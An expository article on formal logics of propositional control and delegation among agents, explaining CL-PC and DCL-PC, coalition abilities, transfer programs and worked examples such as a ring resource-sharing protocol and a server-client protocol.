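# Formal logics of control and delegation among agents

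## What it means to control something and to hand that control over

Logics of control and delegation are formal languages for describing systems in which several agents act and each has power over only part of what happens. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a department or a piece of software. One can use these languages to describe who controls what, calculate what each agent or group of agents can bring about, and state exactly what changes when control passes from one agent to another. Computer scientists and logicians have developed most of them since the late 1990s, taking their notions of power from game theory and their formal tools from modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with what is possible, necessary or within someone's ability.

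### A small case

Suppose there are three agents and four facts, p, q, r and s, each either true or false. Controlling a fact means being able to make it true or false at will. Agent 1 controls p and q, agent 2 controls r, and agent 3 controls s. Currently, p and s are true, while q and r are false. Agent 1 now hands control of p to agent 2.

| Variable | Value | Controller before | Controller after |
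|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | agent 1 | agent 2 |
| q | false | agent 1 | agent 1 |
| r | false | agent 2 | agent 2 |
| s | true | agent 3 | agent 3 |

The table needs only one column of values because the handover changes none of them. p was true while agent 1 controlled it and is still true when agent 2 receives it. Agent 2 may then make p false, but that is a separate event. A *transfer* is an event in which one agent stops controlling a variable and another starts, while the variable's value stays the same.

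Letters such as p are *propositional variables*. A *valuation* assigns true or false to every variable, so four variables allow sixteen valuations. An *allocation* records which agent controls which variable. With three agents, four variables and one controller for each variable, there are 81 possible allocations. In *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010) build a model from only the agents, the variables, an allocation and a valuation. An agent can change the valuation by setting its own variables, or change the allocation by transferring a variable, and neither action changes the other component. Van der Hoek and colleagues call power over facts *first-order control* and power over who controls what *second-order control*.

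A *coalition* is any set of agents, from the empty set to the set of all agents. Its members need not have an agreement or a common interest. A coalition controls whatever its members control, so agents 1 and 2 together control p, q and r before and after the handover. Saying that a coalition has an ability assumes that its members succeed in jointly choosing values for their variables. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lesperance (2007) criticize logics of games for often building in very strong assumptions of this sort.

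*On Logics of Strategic Ability based on Propositional Control*, by Belardinelli and Herzig, spells out three further assumptions behind the small case. Every variable has a controller, no variable has more than one (*exclusive control*), and a controller can give its variables any combination of values in any situation. Many real systems violate all three (two people can hold keys to the same door, and nobody controls the weather), but the simplest logics adopt them, and the basic notions are easiest to learn in those logics.

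### What an agent can bring about

A formula combines variables using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or", allowing both), → ("if … then") and ↔ ("has the same truth value as"). If it contains nothing else, it is an *objective formula*, and its truth depends only on the valuation. Expressing ability also requires a *modal operator*, a symbol that, placed in front of a formula, yields a new formula whose truth depends on situations other than the present one. Here those situations are valuations that some coalition could produce.

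The basic operator is *contingent ability*. The formula ◇_C φ is true when coalition C can make φ true by resetting its own variables while everyone else's stay as they are. In the small case, before the handover, agent 1 can set q to true and r is already false, so ◇_1 (q ∧ ¬r) is true. Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control*, describe the operator as what C can ensure provided that the players outside C keep their current choice. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, express the same "other things being equal" condition through a translation in which C can contingently achieve φ just when the other agents' present choices do not rule φ out.

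A formula is *valid* if it is true in every model, whatever the allocation and valuation. ◇_1 (q ∧ ¬r) is true in the small case but not valid, since it is false when agent 2 sets r to true. φ → ◇_C φ is valid because, if φ is already true, C can "achieve" it by leaving its variables alone. This law leads to a problem discussed below.

The *dual* of ◇_C is □_C, where □_C φ abbreviates ¬◇_C ¬φ. It means that φ is true however C resets its variables, provided nobody else changes theirs. In the small case, □_1 ¬r is true because r is false and agent 1 cannot change it. Since C cannot make φ false when □_C φ holds, the formula often marks a limit on C's control.

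The box can also be applied to the *other* agents. □_others φ, where "others" stands for everyone outside C, is true when φ holds whatever the others do, as long as C's variables keep their current values. If C can reset its variables so that φ then holds whatever the others do, logicians say that C has *α-ability* for φ, written ◇_C □_others φ. For example, agent 1 has this ability for p ∨ r because it can set p to true, which makes p ∨ r true whatever agents 2 and 3 do.

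Swapping the two operators gives *β-ability*, □_others ◇_C φ. Whatever the others do, C has some reply that makes φ true, though the reply may depend on what they do. Consider p ↔ ¬r, which is true when p and r have different values. Whichever value agent 2 gives r, agent 1 can give p the opposite one. Agent 1 therefore has β-ability for p ↔ ¬r, but not α-ability, because once agent 1 has fixed p, agent 2 can set r to match. Troquard and colleagues call the α notion pessimistic and the β notion optimistic. The β notion is optimistic largely because it ignores whether C knows what the others have done. *Knowledge and Control* (van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, 2011) illustrates this with a goal of the same form, where an agent must see the other variable to know which value to pick.

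| Agent 1's goal, before the handover | Contingent ability | β-ability | α-ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| q ∧ ¬r | yes | no | no |
| p ↔ ¬r | yes | yes | no |
| p ∨ r | yes | yes | yes |

The pattern in the table holds in general. α-ability implies β-ability, because a choice that works whatever the others do also works as a reply to each particular thing they might do. β-ability implies contingent ability, because what the others are currently doing is one of the things they might do. The first two rows show that neither converse holds.

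The abilities also differ in whether they depend on the current valuation, which may matter more to anyone modelling a real system. Troquard and colleagues observe that α-ability does not depend on it, because C's choice and the others' choices together overwrite every variable. The same reasoning covers β-ability. Contingent ability is assessed with outsiders' variables held at their current values, so it can change when those values do. As long as every agent keeps control of the same variables, an agent's α- and β-abilities stay fixed however often the values change. The agent can, however, gain or lose a contingent ability when an outsider changes the value of a single variable.

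### Contingent ability is not a guarantee

The most common mistake in reading these logics is to take ◇_C φ to mean that C can secure φ. The two are easy to confuse because "C can bring about φ" is a natural paraphrase of both.

In the small case, agent 1 can contingently make p and r equal by setting p to false, and agent 2 can contingently keep them unequal by leaving r alone. So ◇_1 (p ↔ r) and ◇_2 ¬(p ↔ r) are both true. They cannot both be guarantees, because if one agent could guarantee φ and another could guarantee ¬φ, they could both do so and make φ and ¬φ true together, which is a contradiction.

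A transfer makes the error more serious. Before handing over p, agent 1 could guarantee p ∨ r. Afterwards it controls only q and can no longer do so, because agent 2 now controls both p and r and may set both to false. Yet ◇_1 (p ∨ r) is still true by the law above, since p happens to be true, agent 2 has not moved, and p ∨ r holds if agent 1 does nothing. Someone who checked only contingent ability would wrongly conclude that the transfer had not reduced agent 1's power over p ∨ r, when it had removed that power entirely.

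The formula controls(C, φ) abbreviates ◇_C φ ∧ ◇_C ¬φ, meaning that, as things stand, C can make φ true and can make it false. For a single variable, this matches the allocation, so controls(1, p) is true exactly when the allocation gives p to agent 1. For a compound formula, it can also depend on the current values of variables that C does not control. In the small case, agent 1 controls p ∧ s before the handover, although s belongs to agent 3, because s is true and the conjunction therefore has the same truth value as p. If agent 3 sets s to false, agent 1 no longer controls p ∧ s, though no variable has changed hands. Van der Hoek and colleagues give an example of this type. They also state that if φ is an objective formula that is neither valid nor contradictory, and C controls every variable in it, then C controls φ. The converse fails, since agent 1 can control p ∧ s without controlling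 s.

*Beyond Ability* (2026), a recent paper on Coalition Logic, classifies a coalition's power over φ by whether it can guarantee φ, guarantee ¬φ, guarantee either at choice, or guarantee neither, which it calls "full inability". By the definition above, agent 1 controls the formula p ↔ r, since it can make the formula true or false while r stays fixed. But agent 2 can always respond by flipping r, so agent 1 can guarantee neither p ↔ r nor its negation. Agent 1 therefore has both control and full inability over the same formula. This is consistent because one literature defines "control" with the other agents' choices held fixed, while the other lets those choices change.

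### Where the power comes from

Logics of what agents can guarantee came first. Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) attached a strategic game to every state of a system and proposed a logic in which ⟨C⟩φ means that coalition C can guarantee an outcome where φ is true. This became Coalition Logic. In the 2002 version, *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, each agent takes an action at the current state, and the actions together determine the next state. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed over the same years, extends the idea from a single step to what a coalition can enforce over time.

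Wang (2026) points out in *A Logic of Inability* that when C cannot ensure φ, φ may still be true at this moment, and C's opponents may also be unable to ensure ¬φ. In the small case, agent 1 cannot guarantee that p and r differ, and agents 2 and 3 together cannot guarantee that they match.

Neither Coalition Logic nor ATL explains why a coalition has the powers it has. In the words of van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005), in *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control*, "powers are simply defined in the models that underpin the logic". This is fine for many purposes, but it makes changes of power awkward to study, because the model contains nothing that one agent could pass to another. To represent such a change, one would have to rewrite the available actions and their outcomes by hand.

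The remedy came from Mocha, a program for automatically checking properties of multi-agent systems, which required its users to name the one agent that controls each variable. Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge (2005) turned this convention into the Coalition Logic of Propositional Control (CL-PC), in which the powers of agents and coalitions derive from the allocation of variables to agents. Its basic operator, ◇_C, expresses contingent ability. The formula ◇_C □_others φ expresses that coalition C can guarantee φ, which is why Herzig and Troquard can describe CL-PC as a reconstruction of Coalition Logic.

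Belardinelli and Herzig report that if one reads ⟨C⟩φ as ◇_C □_others φ, every law of Coalition Logic is valid in CL-PC, but the reconstruction is not exact because CL-PC also has laws that Coalition Logic lacks. Under one of these, a coalition that can guarantee "a or b", for two variables a and b, can guarantee a or can guarantee b. This holds because the coalition must own at least one of the variables; otherwise the others could set both to false. The law is hard to believe as a general truth about ability. Belardinelli and Herzig object that a person may be able to throw a coin onto a chessboard without being able to make it land on a white square, or to make it land on a black one. Explaining power by ownership therefore suits systems whose parts set and unset separate bits, but fits less well where skill, chance or physical constraint ties outcomes together.

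A second limitation of CL-PC, which its inventors acknowledged at once, is that the allocation of variables to agents never changes. Van der Hoek and colleagues give two reasons for letting it change. Human organisations constantly delegate power, partly to avoid bottlenecks at the centre. In open computer systems, where agents join and leave while the system is running, nobody may know in advance which agent will fill which role. They therefore developed DCL-PC, first presented in 2005 and worked out in full by 2010, which extends CL-PC with programs that transfer control of variables from one agent to another.

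### Three things called delegation

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge called these programs "delegation programs" in their 2005 paper. The later, fuller treatment calls them "transfer programs", which is a better name because "delegation" covers at least three different arrangements.

Suppose a club's treasurer controls its bank account. She can *move control* by stepping down and signing the account over to a successor, after which she can no longer draw on it. She can instead keep the account and *authorise* the secretary to sign cheques in her name, in which case she can still sign them herself and can cancel the arrangement. Or she can give the secretary the *task* of seeing that the rent is paid on the first of the month, and hold him responsible if it is not. He might have no access to the account and have to chase her for the money.

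In DCL-PC, a transfer means only that control moves from one agent to another. Modelling authorisation as a transfer gives wrong answers. Suppose agent 1 merely permits agent 2 to set p on its behalf. Under exclusive control, the modeller has to assign p to one agent. If p stays with agent 1, the model omits agent 2's new power. If p goes to agent 2, then in the model agent 1 cannot guarantee p ∨ r, even though it can still set p itself and could withdraw the permission if agent 2 started to interfere. Representing authorisation correctly requires shared control or a separate record of who has permitted what.

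Delegating a task need not change the allocation. Agent 1 might instruct agent 3 to make sure that r becomes true, and blame it if r stays false. Neither the allocation nor the valuation represents that duty, so further concepts are needed to express who is responsible for what. But the logic of control can still show that the instruction is a bad one. Since r is false and agent 2 controls it, ◇_3 r is false, which means agent 3 is now responsible for something it cannot bring about.

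## Writing a transfer of control as a program

Agent 3, told to make r true, could do so if agent 2 first gave it control of r. DCL-PC represents this handover with the *transfer program* 2 ⇝_r 3. The formula ⟨2 ⇝_r 3⟩ ◇_3 r is true when the handover can take place and agent 3 can then make r true, and it is true in the small case.

### The basic step

The smallest transfer program has the form i ⇝_p j, which means "agent i gives control of p to agent j". Its only precondition is that i controls p, and its only effect is to move p from i to j in the allocation.

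In the small case, 1 ⇝_p 2 and 2 ⇝_r 1 can each run. The program 1 ⇝_r 2 cannot run, even though agent 2 already has r, because agent 1 does not control r. An agent can also give a variable to itself if it controls that variable, but this changes nothing.

The transfer does not require agent j's consent. If the handover being modelled does, the modeller has to add that condition, for example as a variable that j controls and that the program tests before the transfer.

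### Combining steps

Van der Hoek and colleagues build larger programs with four constructs from propositional dynamic logic (PDL), which Fischer and Ladner introduced in 1979 for reasoning about computer programs. What a basic program does in PDL depends on the model, but every basic program in DCL-PC is a transfer, with the fixed meaning just given. τ stands for any program.

| Program | Meaning | In the small case |
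|---|---|---|
| τ₁ ; τ₂ | run τ₁, then τ₂ | 1 ⇝_p 2 ; 2 ⇝_p 3 moves p to agent 3 by way of agent 2 |
| τ₁ ∪ τ₂ | run one or the other | 1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 1 ⇝_q 2 gives agent 2 either p or q |
| τ∗ | run τ any finite number of times, possibly zero | (1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 1 ⇝_q 2)∗ gives agent 2 neither, one or both |
| φ? | go on if φ is true, otherwise fail | p? succeeds, q? fails, and neither changes anything |

Order matters in a sequence. Reversing the first example gives 2 ⇝_p 3 ; 1 ⇝_p 2, which cannot run because agent 2 does not yet have p when it has to transfer it to agent 3. In τ₁ ∪ τ₂, no particular agent makes the choice. The program allows either option, and the formula around it determines whether it is enough for one of them to lead to the desired result.

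A test on its own is not an "if". Van der Hoek and colleagues paraphrase p? ; 1 ⇝_p 2 as "if p is true, then agent 1 gives p to agent 2", which is natural English but slightly misleading. When p is false, this program does not skip the handover and carry on. It has no run at all. A proper conditional needs a branch for each case:

- if φ then τ₁ else τ₂ = (φ? ; τ₁) ∪ (¬φ? ; τ₂)
- while φ do τ = (φ? ; τ)∗ ; ¬φ?
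- skip = ⊤?, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true
- fail = ⊥?, where ⊥ is a formula that is always false

In the conditional, exactly one of the two tests succeeds, so only one branch can run. In the loop, the star allows any number of rounds, but φ must be true before each round and false at the end, so the only possible runs are those of an ordinary "while" loop.

Suppose agent 1 is to hand over variables until agent 2 can make q ∧ r true:

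while ¬◇_2 (q ∧ r) do (1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 1 ⇝_q 2)

At the start, agent 2 controls r but not q, and q is false, so the loop begins. If agent 1 gives away q, the loop ends after one round. If agent 1 gives away p first, agent 2 still cannot make q true, so agent 1 gives away q in a second round. Both runs finish, but with different allocations of control.

The condition of a loop has to concern control or ability. Transfers never change a truth value, so an objective condition is either false at the outset, in which case the loop does nothing, or true for good, in which case the loop never ends. "While p do 1 ⇝_p 2" looks harmless and has no finishing run whenever p is true. (The star only makes programs shorter to write. With finitely many agents and variables one can always eliminate it, as the section on general laws explains.)

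### Some run or every run

Two operators connect programs with formulas. The formula ⟨τ⟩φ is true when at least one run of τ finishes in a situation where φ is true. Its dual, [τ]φ, abbreviates ¬⟨τ⟩¬φ and is true when every run of τ that finishes ends in a situation where φ is true. Let τ be 1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 1 ⇝_q 2. Then ⟨τ⟩ ◇_2 q is true in the small case because agent 1 may give q to agent 2, but [τ] ◇_2 q is false because agent 1 may give p instead, and agent 2 then cannot change q.

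If τ cannot run, the dual [τ]φ is true for every φ, because no run ends with φ false. Suppose someone checking the plan for agent 3 types the wrong giver and tests [1 ⇝_r 3] ◇_3 r. The formula is true only because agent 1 has no r to give, which also makes [1 ⇝_r 3] ⊥ true. The person checking could wrongly conclude that the plan works.

The same problem is harder to notice in loops. Suppose agent 1 hands variables to agent 2 until agent 2 can achieve r ∧ ¬s. Agent 2 can never achieve this, because s is true and belongs to agent 3. After two rounds agent 1 has no variables left to give, so the loop has no finishing run. The formula "after every run of this loop, agent 2 can achieve r ∧ ¬s" is still true. More generally, [while ¬χ do τ] χ is valid for any χ and τ, because the loop stops only when χ holds.

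This behaviour comes from the older tradition of program verification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, the formula A → [α]B expresses *partial correctness*, which means that if A holds and the program α finishes, B holds afterwards. A program that never finishes is partially correct for any B.

The remedy is to check separately that the program can run. Van Eijck and Stokhof (2005), in *The Gamut of Dynamic Logics*, read ⟨α⟩⊤ as "α has at least one successful computation" and [α]⊥ as "α fails". A single transfer is easy to check because ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩⊤ is true exactly when i controls p. It also has at most one outcome, so ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩φ alone establishes that the transfer can happen and that φ holds afterwards.

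With open choices, one should check ⟨τ⟩⊤ ∧ [τ]φ, but even this can miss an option that cannot be executed. In the small case, 1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 3 ⇝_q 2 passes the check for φ = controls(2, p), although the second option cannot run because agent 3 does not have q. The first option is enough to satisfy ⟨τ⟩⊤, and [τ]φ only tests the outcomes of options that can run. If every option is supposed to work, each needs its own check.

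### Programs as relations between models

The *direct semantics* of DCL-PC defines these ideas precisely. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) gives a compact version in which a model is a pair (V, ξ). V is the set of true variables, and ξ is the allocation, a function that maps each variable p to the agent ξ(p) who controls it. A program is a relation that links each starting model to every model in which a run from it can end.

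- i ⇝_p j links (V, ξ) to (V, ξ′) when ξ(p) = i, ξ′(p) = j, and ξ′(q) = ξ(q) for every other variable q.
- τ₁ ; τ₂ links M to M′ when τ₁ links M to some model that τ₂ links to M′.
- τ₁ ∪ τ₂ links M to M′ when τ₁ does or τ₂ does.
- τ∗ links M to M′ when a chain of zero or more τ-links leads from M to M′.
- φ? links M to itself when φ is true in M, and to nothing otherwise.

The formula ⟨τ⟩φ is then true in M when τ links M to some model where φ is true. A transfer keeps values fixed because the same V appears on both sides of the first clause. In the small case, 1 ⇝_p 2 links ({p, s}, ξ) to ({p, s}, ξ′), where ξ and ξ′ differ only at p.

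Such a relation records only where runs start and end. Van Eijck and Stokhof point out that this kind of semantics cannot distinguish a program that aborts from one that loops forever. In DCL-PC, "fail" and "while ⊤ do skip" both relate no models, so they are the same program. Distinguishing them would require a semantics that follows the computation step by step.

The relation for contingent ability instead keeps the allocation fixed and lets the valuation vary. ◇_C φ is true in (V, ξ) when φ is true in some (U, ξ) such that U and V agree on every variable that C does *not* control.

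In the first version of the logic, the grammar of van der Hoek and Wooldridge allowed a program operator only in front of a formula of CL-PC. The 2010 grammar lets the two kinds of operator nest freely, so one can now describe a loan:

⟨1 ⇝_p 2⟩ ◇_2 (¬p ∧ ⟨2 ⇝_p 1⟩ controls(1, p))

Agent 1 lends control of p to agent 2, agent 2 sets p to false, and agent 1 gets control back. The formula is true in the small case.

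### Layers of valuations

The second semantics is a *Kripke semantics*, the usual kind for modal logics. Formulas are true or false at points, and each operator is evaluated by following arrows from one point to others. This semantics combines all the models for a given set of agents and variables into one structure. Each allocation is a layer, and each layer contains one point for every valuation. The small case has 81 layers of 16 points, or 1,296 points.

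When an agent sets its variables, the system moves "horizontally" to another point in the same layer, while a transfer moves it "vertically" to the point with the same valuation in another layer. In the small case, counting the current point, agent 1 can reach four points by resetting p and q, and agent 2 can reach two by resetting r. After 1 ⇝_p 2, the system is in a layer where agent 1 can reach two points and agent 2 can reach four. Van der Hoek and colleagues use this picture mainly to prove that their axioms are complete, and they state that it always makes the same formulas true as the direct semantics does.

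It does so only if one corrects a clause. For a coalition C, the relation should link two points of a layer when their valuations agree on every variable outside C's control, as in the direct semantics. The clause printed in the 2010 paper instead links them only when *every member's* own relation does. In the small case, agent 1 alone can change only p and q, and agent 2 alone can change only r, so the only valuation that each could reach alone is the current one. Under the printed clause, then, ◇_1 q is true and ◇_1,2 q is false, even though adding agent 2 should not remove agent 1's power over q. The printed clause also wrongly lets the empty coalition reach any valuation, since there are no members to impose a condition.

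The printed clause is a writing error. The remark after it gives the correct condition, that the two points are the same except for at most the variables that C controls. One of the paper's axioms also makes a joint reset by two coalitions equivalent to a reset by one followed by a reset by the other. An implementation based on the printed clause will give wrong answers for every coalition except those with a single member.

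### A resource that goes round a ring

The 2010 paper specifies two protocols, the first for sharing a resource. In this protocol, n agents form a ring, and a variable p stands for the resource. Each agent i has a flag f_i, which it sets to true when it wants p. The agents want to control p, not merely to have it take a certain value from time to time, which a central scheduler could arrange.

The program grant(i) describes what agent i does when its turn comes. If i does not control p, it skips. If i controls p, it checks the other agents' flags in ring order, starting with i + 1, and gives p to the first agent whose flag is up. If no flag is up, i keeps p. The program pass-on(i, j) is the sequence grant(i) ; grant(i + 1) ; …, ending with the grant program of the agent just before j.

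Take four agents. Agent 1 controls p, which is false, and agents 3 and 4 have raised their flags. Here is pass-on(1, 4):

| Step | Controller before | What happens | Controller after |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant(1) | agent 1 | f_2 is false and f_3 is true, so 1 ⇝_p 3 runs | agent 3 |
| grant(2) | agent 3 | agent 2 does not control p and skips | agent 3 |
| grant(3) | agent 3 | f_4 is true, so 3 ⇝_p 4 runs | agent 4 |

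Agent 4 ends up with p, which is still false. More generally, van der Hoek and colleagues state that if f_j is true and one of the agents from i to j − 1 controls p, then [pass-on(i, j)] controls(j, p). p can never skip j because each holder gives it to the nearest flagged agent ahead, which is either j or an agent before j whose turn is still to come.

They state a stronger result for a full circuit. If f_i is true, then pass-on(i + 1, i), which gives everyone except i a turn, satisfies both ⟨…⟩ controls(i, p) and […] controls(i, p). Because the ⟨…⟩ formula holds, the […] formula cannot be vacuously true. The result holds whichever agent controls p at the start. If i already controls it, everyone else skips.

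The ring order makes the protocol fair. If each holder searched from agent 1 upwards, agents 1 and 2 could keep their flags up and pass p back and forth while agent 3 waited forever.

The example also shows that a transfer program leaves out much of what the agents do. Agent 3 held p between two steps, but the program has no step in which agent 3 uses p or lowers its flag afterwards. Agents also raise their flags outside the program. If agent 4's flag were down, one could write ◇_4 [pass-on(1, 4)] controls(4, p), meaning that agent 4 can set its own variables so that the program then gives it control of p.

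### A server and two clients

The second protocol concerns the values of variables as well as who controls them. Client 1 can control variable a, client 2 can control variable b, and a server controls whichever variables the clients do not. The server wants to prevent a and b from being true together, while the clients want at least one of them to be true. The invariant, Inv, is that one client controls its own variable and the server controls the other. Three agents and two variables allow nine allocations of control, and Inv holds in two of them.

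One round of the protocol is a choice between two swaps:

(controls(server, a)? ; server ⇝_a client1 ; client2 ⇝_b server)
∪ (controls(server, b)? ; server ⇝_b client2 ; client1 ⇝_a server)

The whole program, β, applies the star operator to this round, so the round runs zero or more times. Suppose the server controls a, which is false, and client 2 controls b, which is true.

| Moment | Controller of a (false) | Controller of b (true) | Inv |
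|---|---|---|---|
| start | server | client 2 | true |
| after server ⇝_a client1 | client 1 | client 2 | false |
| after client2 ⇝_b server | client 1 | server | true |

The next round can only take the second branch, which restores the starting allocation. So Inv → [β] Inv is valid. Van der Hoek and colleagues add that after any run of β, the server can make a ∧ b false and the clients can make a ∨ b true. They write these as contingent abilities, but both are α-abilities. The server can set its one variable to false, the client who holds the other variable can set it to true, and nobody else can undo either choice.

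Because β is a starred program, it can always run by doing nothing, so ⟨β⟩⊤ is true even if the server controls both variables and no swap is possible. To confirm that the protocol can make progress, one has to check that a single round can run without the star. Under Inv, it can.

The middle row of the table shows that the server controls nothing between the two transfers. If client 1 set a to true then, both variables would be true and the server could not prevent it. The formula [β] Inv does not reveal this because it concerns only the points where β ends. Reversing the transfers would protect the server, but the clients would then control nothing between the transfers and could not ensure a ∨ b. A modeller can find the problem by splitting the program in two and checking Inv after the first half, where it fails.

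### What a transfer program cannot express

DCL-PC has no construct for simultaneous transfers, so it cannot express a true exchange, in which both variables change hands at once with no gap between the transfers. An agent also cannot set one variable at the same time as it gives away another. If the transfers involve different variables, writing them one after the other gives the correct final allocation in either order, but it adds an intermediate state that a true exchange would not have. This state matters only if an agent can act in it.

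Adding the missing construct is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension of PDL with the *intersection* of two programs, which links a start state to an end state only if each program separately links them. This doesn't help here because giving a to client 1 and giving b to the server lead to different allocations, so their intersection is empty. In Peleg's variant, a program run in parallel leads from one state to a *set* of states. *Resource Separation in Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments* (2021) calls the addition of parallel composition to PDL "notoriously delicate" and takes an approach from separation logic, in which access to variables is the main resource that parallel programs share.

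Transfer programs also have no step for setting a variable. ◇_C can appear between two programs, as in the loan above, but not inside a loop, so "use the resource, lower the flag, pass it on, repeat" has no direct translation. Van der Hoek and colleagues suggest adding assignments as future work. Herzig and Troquard, in *Dynamic languages of propositional control for protocol specification*, define languages with operators for both assignments and transfers.

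Finally, no one outside the program can act while it runs. If agent 4 in the ring lowered its flag while p was on its way, agent 3 in a real system would find no raised flag ahead and keep the resource. In DCL-PC, all flags keep their values until the program ends, so p goes to agent 4. Van der Hoek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suspect that removing it would require a semantics of parallel action. For now, a result about a long program applies to a real system only if nobody changes a relevant variable before the program has finished.

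## Working out what each agent and coalition can do after a transfer

A transfer program can change only the allocation, so one can see its effect on a coalition by comparing the variables the coalition controls before and after the transfer. If the goal is objective, one can often get the answer from this comparison without looking at the goal itself.

### Who can gain and who can lose

Suppose agent i gives p to a different agent j. A coalition that contains both agents controls the same variables as before, because it had p through i and now has it through j. A coalition that contains neither also controls the same variables, because it never had p. A coalition with j but not i gains p, and a coalition with i but not j loses it.

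With four agents there are 16 coalitions. If agent 1 gives p to agent 2, they divide as follows.

| The coalition contains | Coalitions | Its variables | Its abilities for objective goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 1 and 2 | {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3,4} | the same | unchanged |
| neither 1 nor 2 | ∅, {3}, {4}, {3,4} | the same | unchanged |
| 2 but not 1 | {2}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {2,3,4} | p added | may gain, cannot lose |
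| 1 but not 2 | {1}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,3,4} | p removed | may lose, cannot gain |

Of the 16 coalitions, eight keep exactly the abilities they had, four can only gain abilities and four can only lose them. These proportions are the same for any number of agents.

The proof uses only the direct semantics of van der Hoek and colleagues. The truth of an objective formula φ depends only on the valuation, which a transfer does not change. Since every variable has exactly one controller, the agents outside a coalition C control exactly the variables that C does not. So whether C has contingent, α- or β-ability for φ depends only on φ, the current valuation and the set of variables C controls. If a transfer leaves that set unchanged, it also leaves C's abilities unchanged, which proves the first two rows.

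For the third row, suppose C receives p. It keeps every ability it had:

- *Contingent ability.* C could make φ true by resetting its old variables while p kept its current value. It can still reset them in the same way and leave p alone.
- *α-ability.* C had a choice of values that made φ true whatever the outsiders did with the remaining variables, including p. It can make the same choice and give p either value.
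- *β-ability.* C had a reply to every combination of values the outsiders might choose, including their value for p. Now they choose values for everything of theirs except p. C can set p to true and then reply as it would have done if they had set p to true.

The fourth row follows by the same argument in reverse. Before the transfer, a coalition containing i but not j controlled p as well as everything it controls now, so it had every ability it has now.

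Whether a coalition gains or loses depends on the goal. If p does not occur in φ, the transfer does not change anyone's ability to achieve φ. But the transfer always matters for some goals. Every coalition in the third row can now guarantee p and can now guarantee ¬p, and it could guarantee neither before.

A transfer can change the number of coalitions able to guarantee a given goal. In the small case, agent 1 controls p and q, agent 2 controls r, agent 3 controls s, and agent 1 gives p to agent 2. Before the transfer, agents 1 and 2 have to cooperate to guarantee p ∧ r. Afterwards agent 2 can guarantee it alone, and no coalition has lost the ability. Agents 1 and 2 could each guarantee p ∨ r alone before the transfer. Afterwards only agent 2 can do so alone, and no coalition has gained the ability.

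Gains and losses balance again if one also considers the negation of the goal. A coalition has α-ability for φ exactly when the agents outside it lack β-ability for ¬φ. So when agent 2 gains the power to guarantee p ∧ r, agents 1 and 3 can no longer respond to every choice by agent 2 in a way that prevents p ∧ r.

### The matching example

This example has two agents and two variables. Agent 1 controls p, which is true, and agent 2 controls q, which is false. The goal is p ↔ q, which holds when p and q have the same value. Agent 2 then gives control of q to agent 1.

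| Coalition | Moment | Contingent ability | β-ability | α-ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | before | yes | yes | no |
| agent 1 | after | yes | yes | yes |
| agent 2 | before | yes | yes | no |
| agent 2 | after | no | no | no |
| both agents | before | yes | yes | yes |
| both agents | after | yes | yes | yes |

Before the transfer, each agent can respond to the other's value but cannot guarantee the goal, as was true of agent 1 with p ↔ ¬r in the small case. After the transfer, agent 1 sets both variables, so nobody can interfere. The pair's abilities stay the same because it contains both the giver and the receiver.

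Agent 2 now controls nothing. If p and q had both been true, its entry for contingent ability would still have been "yes", even though it would have controlled nothing then either.

Judging a transfer requires calculating both α-ability, which covers what an agent can guarantee, and β-ability. Here agent 1 gains α-ability, which the β column does not show. Agent 2 had no α-ability to lose, but it can no longer respond to agent 1, and only the β column reliably shows that loss.

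### Pooling variables within a coalition

Transferring variables between members of a coalition does not change what the coalition can do, even if one member ends up with all the coalition's variables. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge express this as a law.

Let C be a coalition and i one of its members. In one run of the program give_C⇝i, some member of C takes one of its variables and either gives it to i or keeps it. The starred program repeats this any number of times. For every objective formula φ, the following is valid:

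◇_C φ ↔ ⟨give_C⇝i∗⟩ ◇_i φ

A coalition can achieve an objective goal exactly when its members can give their variables to i so that i can then achieve the goal alone.

For the left-to-right direction, the members of C give i all their variables. Agent i then controls every variable that C controlled, with the values unchanged, and can reset them just as C would have done. For the right-to-left direction, every handover takes place inside C, so C controls the same variables throughout and can do anything that i can do with some of them. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge state the law for contingent ability, but the same proof works for α- and β-ability.

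In the small case, agents 1 and 2 can together make q ∧ r true. Agent 1 can keep p and give q to agent 2, who already has r and can then achieve the goal alone. If agent 1 instead gave away p and kept q, agent 2 could not achieve the goal alone, so the law does not guarantee that every handover will work.

The law requires the receiver to be a member of the coalition. Suppose C contains only agent 1, who controls q, while agent 2 controls r, which is false. Agent 1 cannot make q ∧ r true, but it can give q to agent 2, who can then do so. The law does not cover this transfer, because agent 2 is outside C and contributes its own variable, r.

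The law also doesn't cover how a transfer affects each giver's own power. Pooling preserves what the members can do if they cooperate. But if the givers hand i control of all their variables, they can no longer change any variable themselves, and i is as free to prevent the goal as to achieve it.

### Goals about control itself

For two different agents i and j, compare these two formulas:

- ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩ ◇_j φ: agent i can give p to agent j, who can then achieve φ.
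- ◇_i,j φ: agents i and j can achieve φ together.

If φ is objective, the first implies the second, by the argument just given. If φ is about who controls what, neither implies the other, as van der Hoek and Wooldridge show with two counterexamples. Both counterexamples work in the small case, with agent 1 as i and agent 2 as j.

Let φ be "agent 2 controls p". Agent 1 can make φ true by giving p to agent 2, so the first formula holds. The second fails because ◇ covers only the setting of variables, which doesn't change who controls p.

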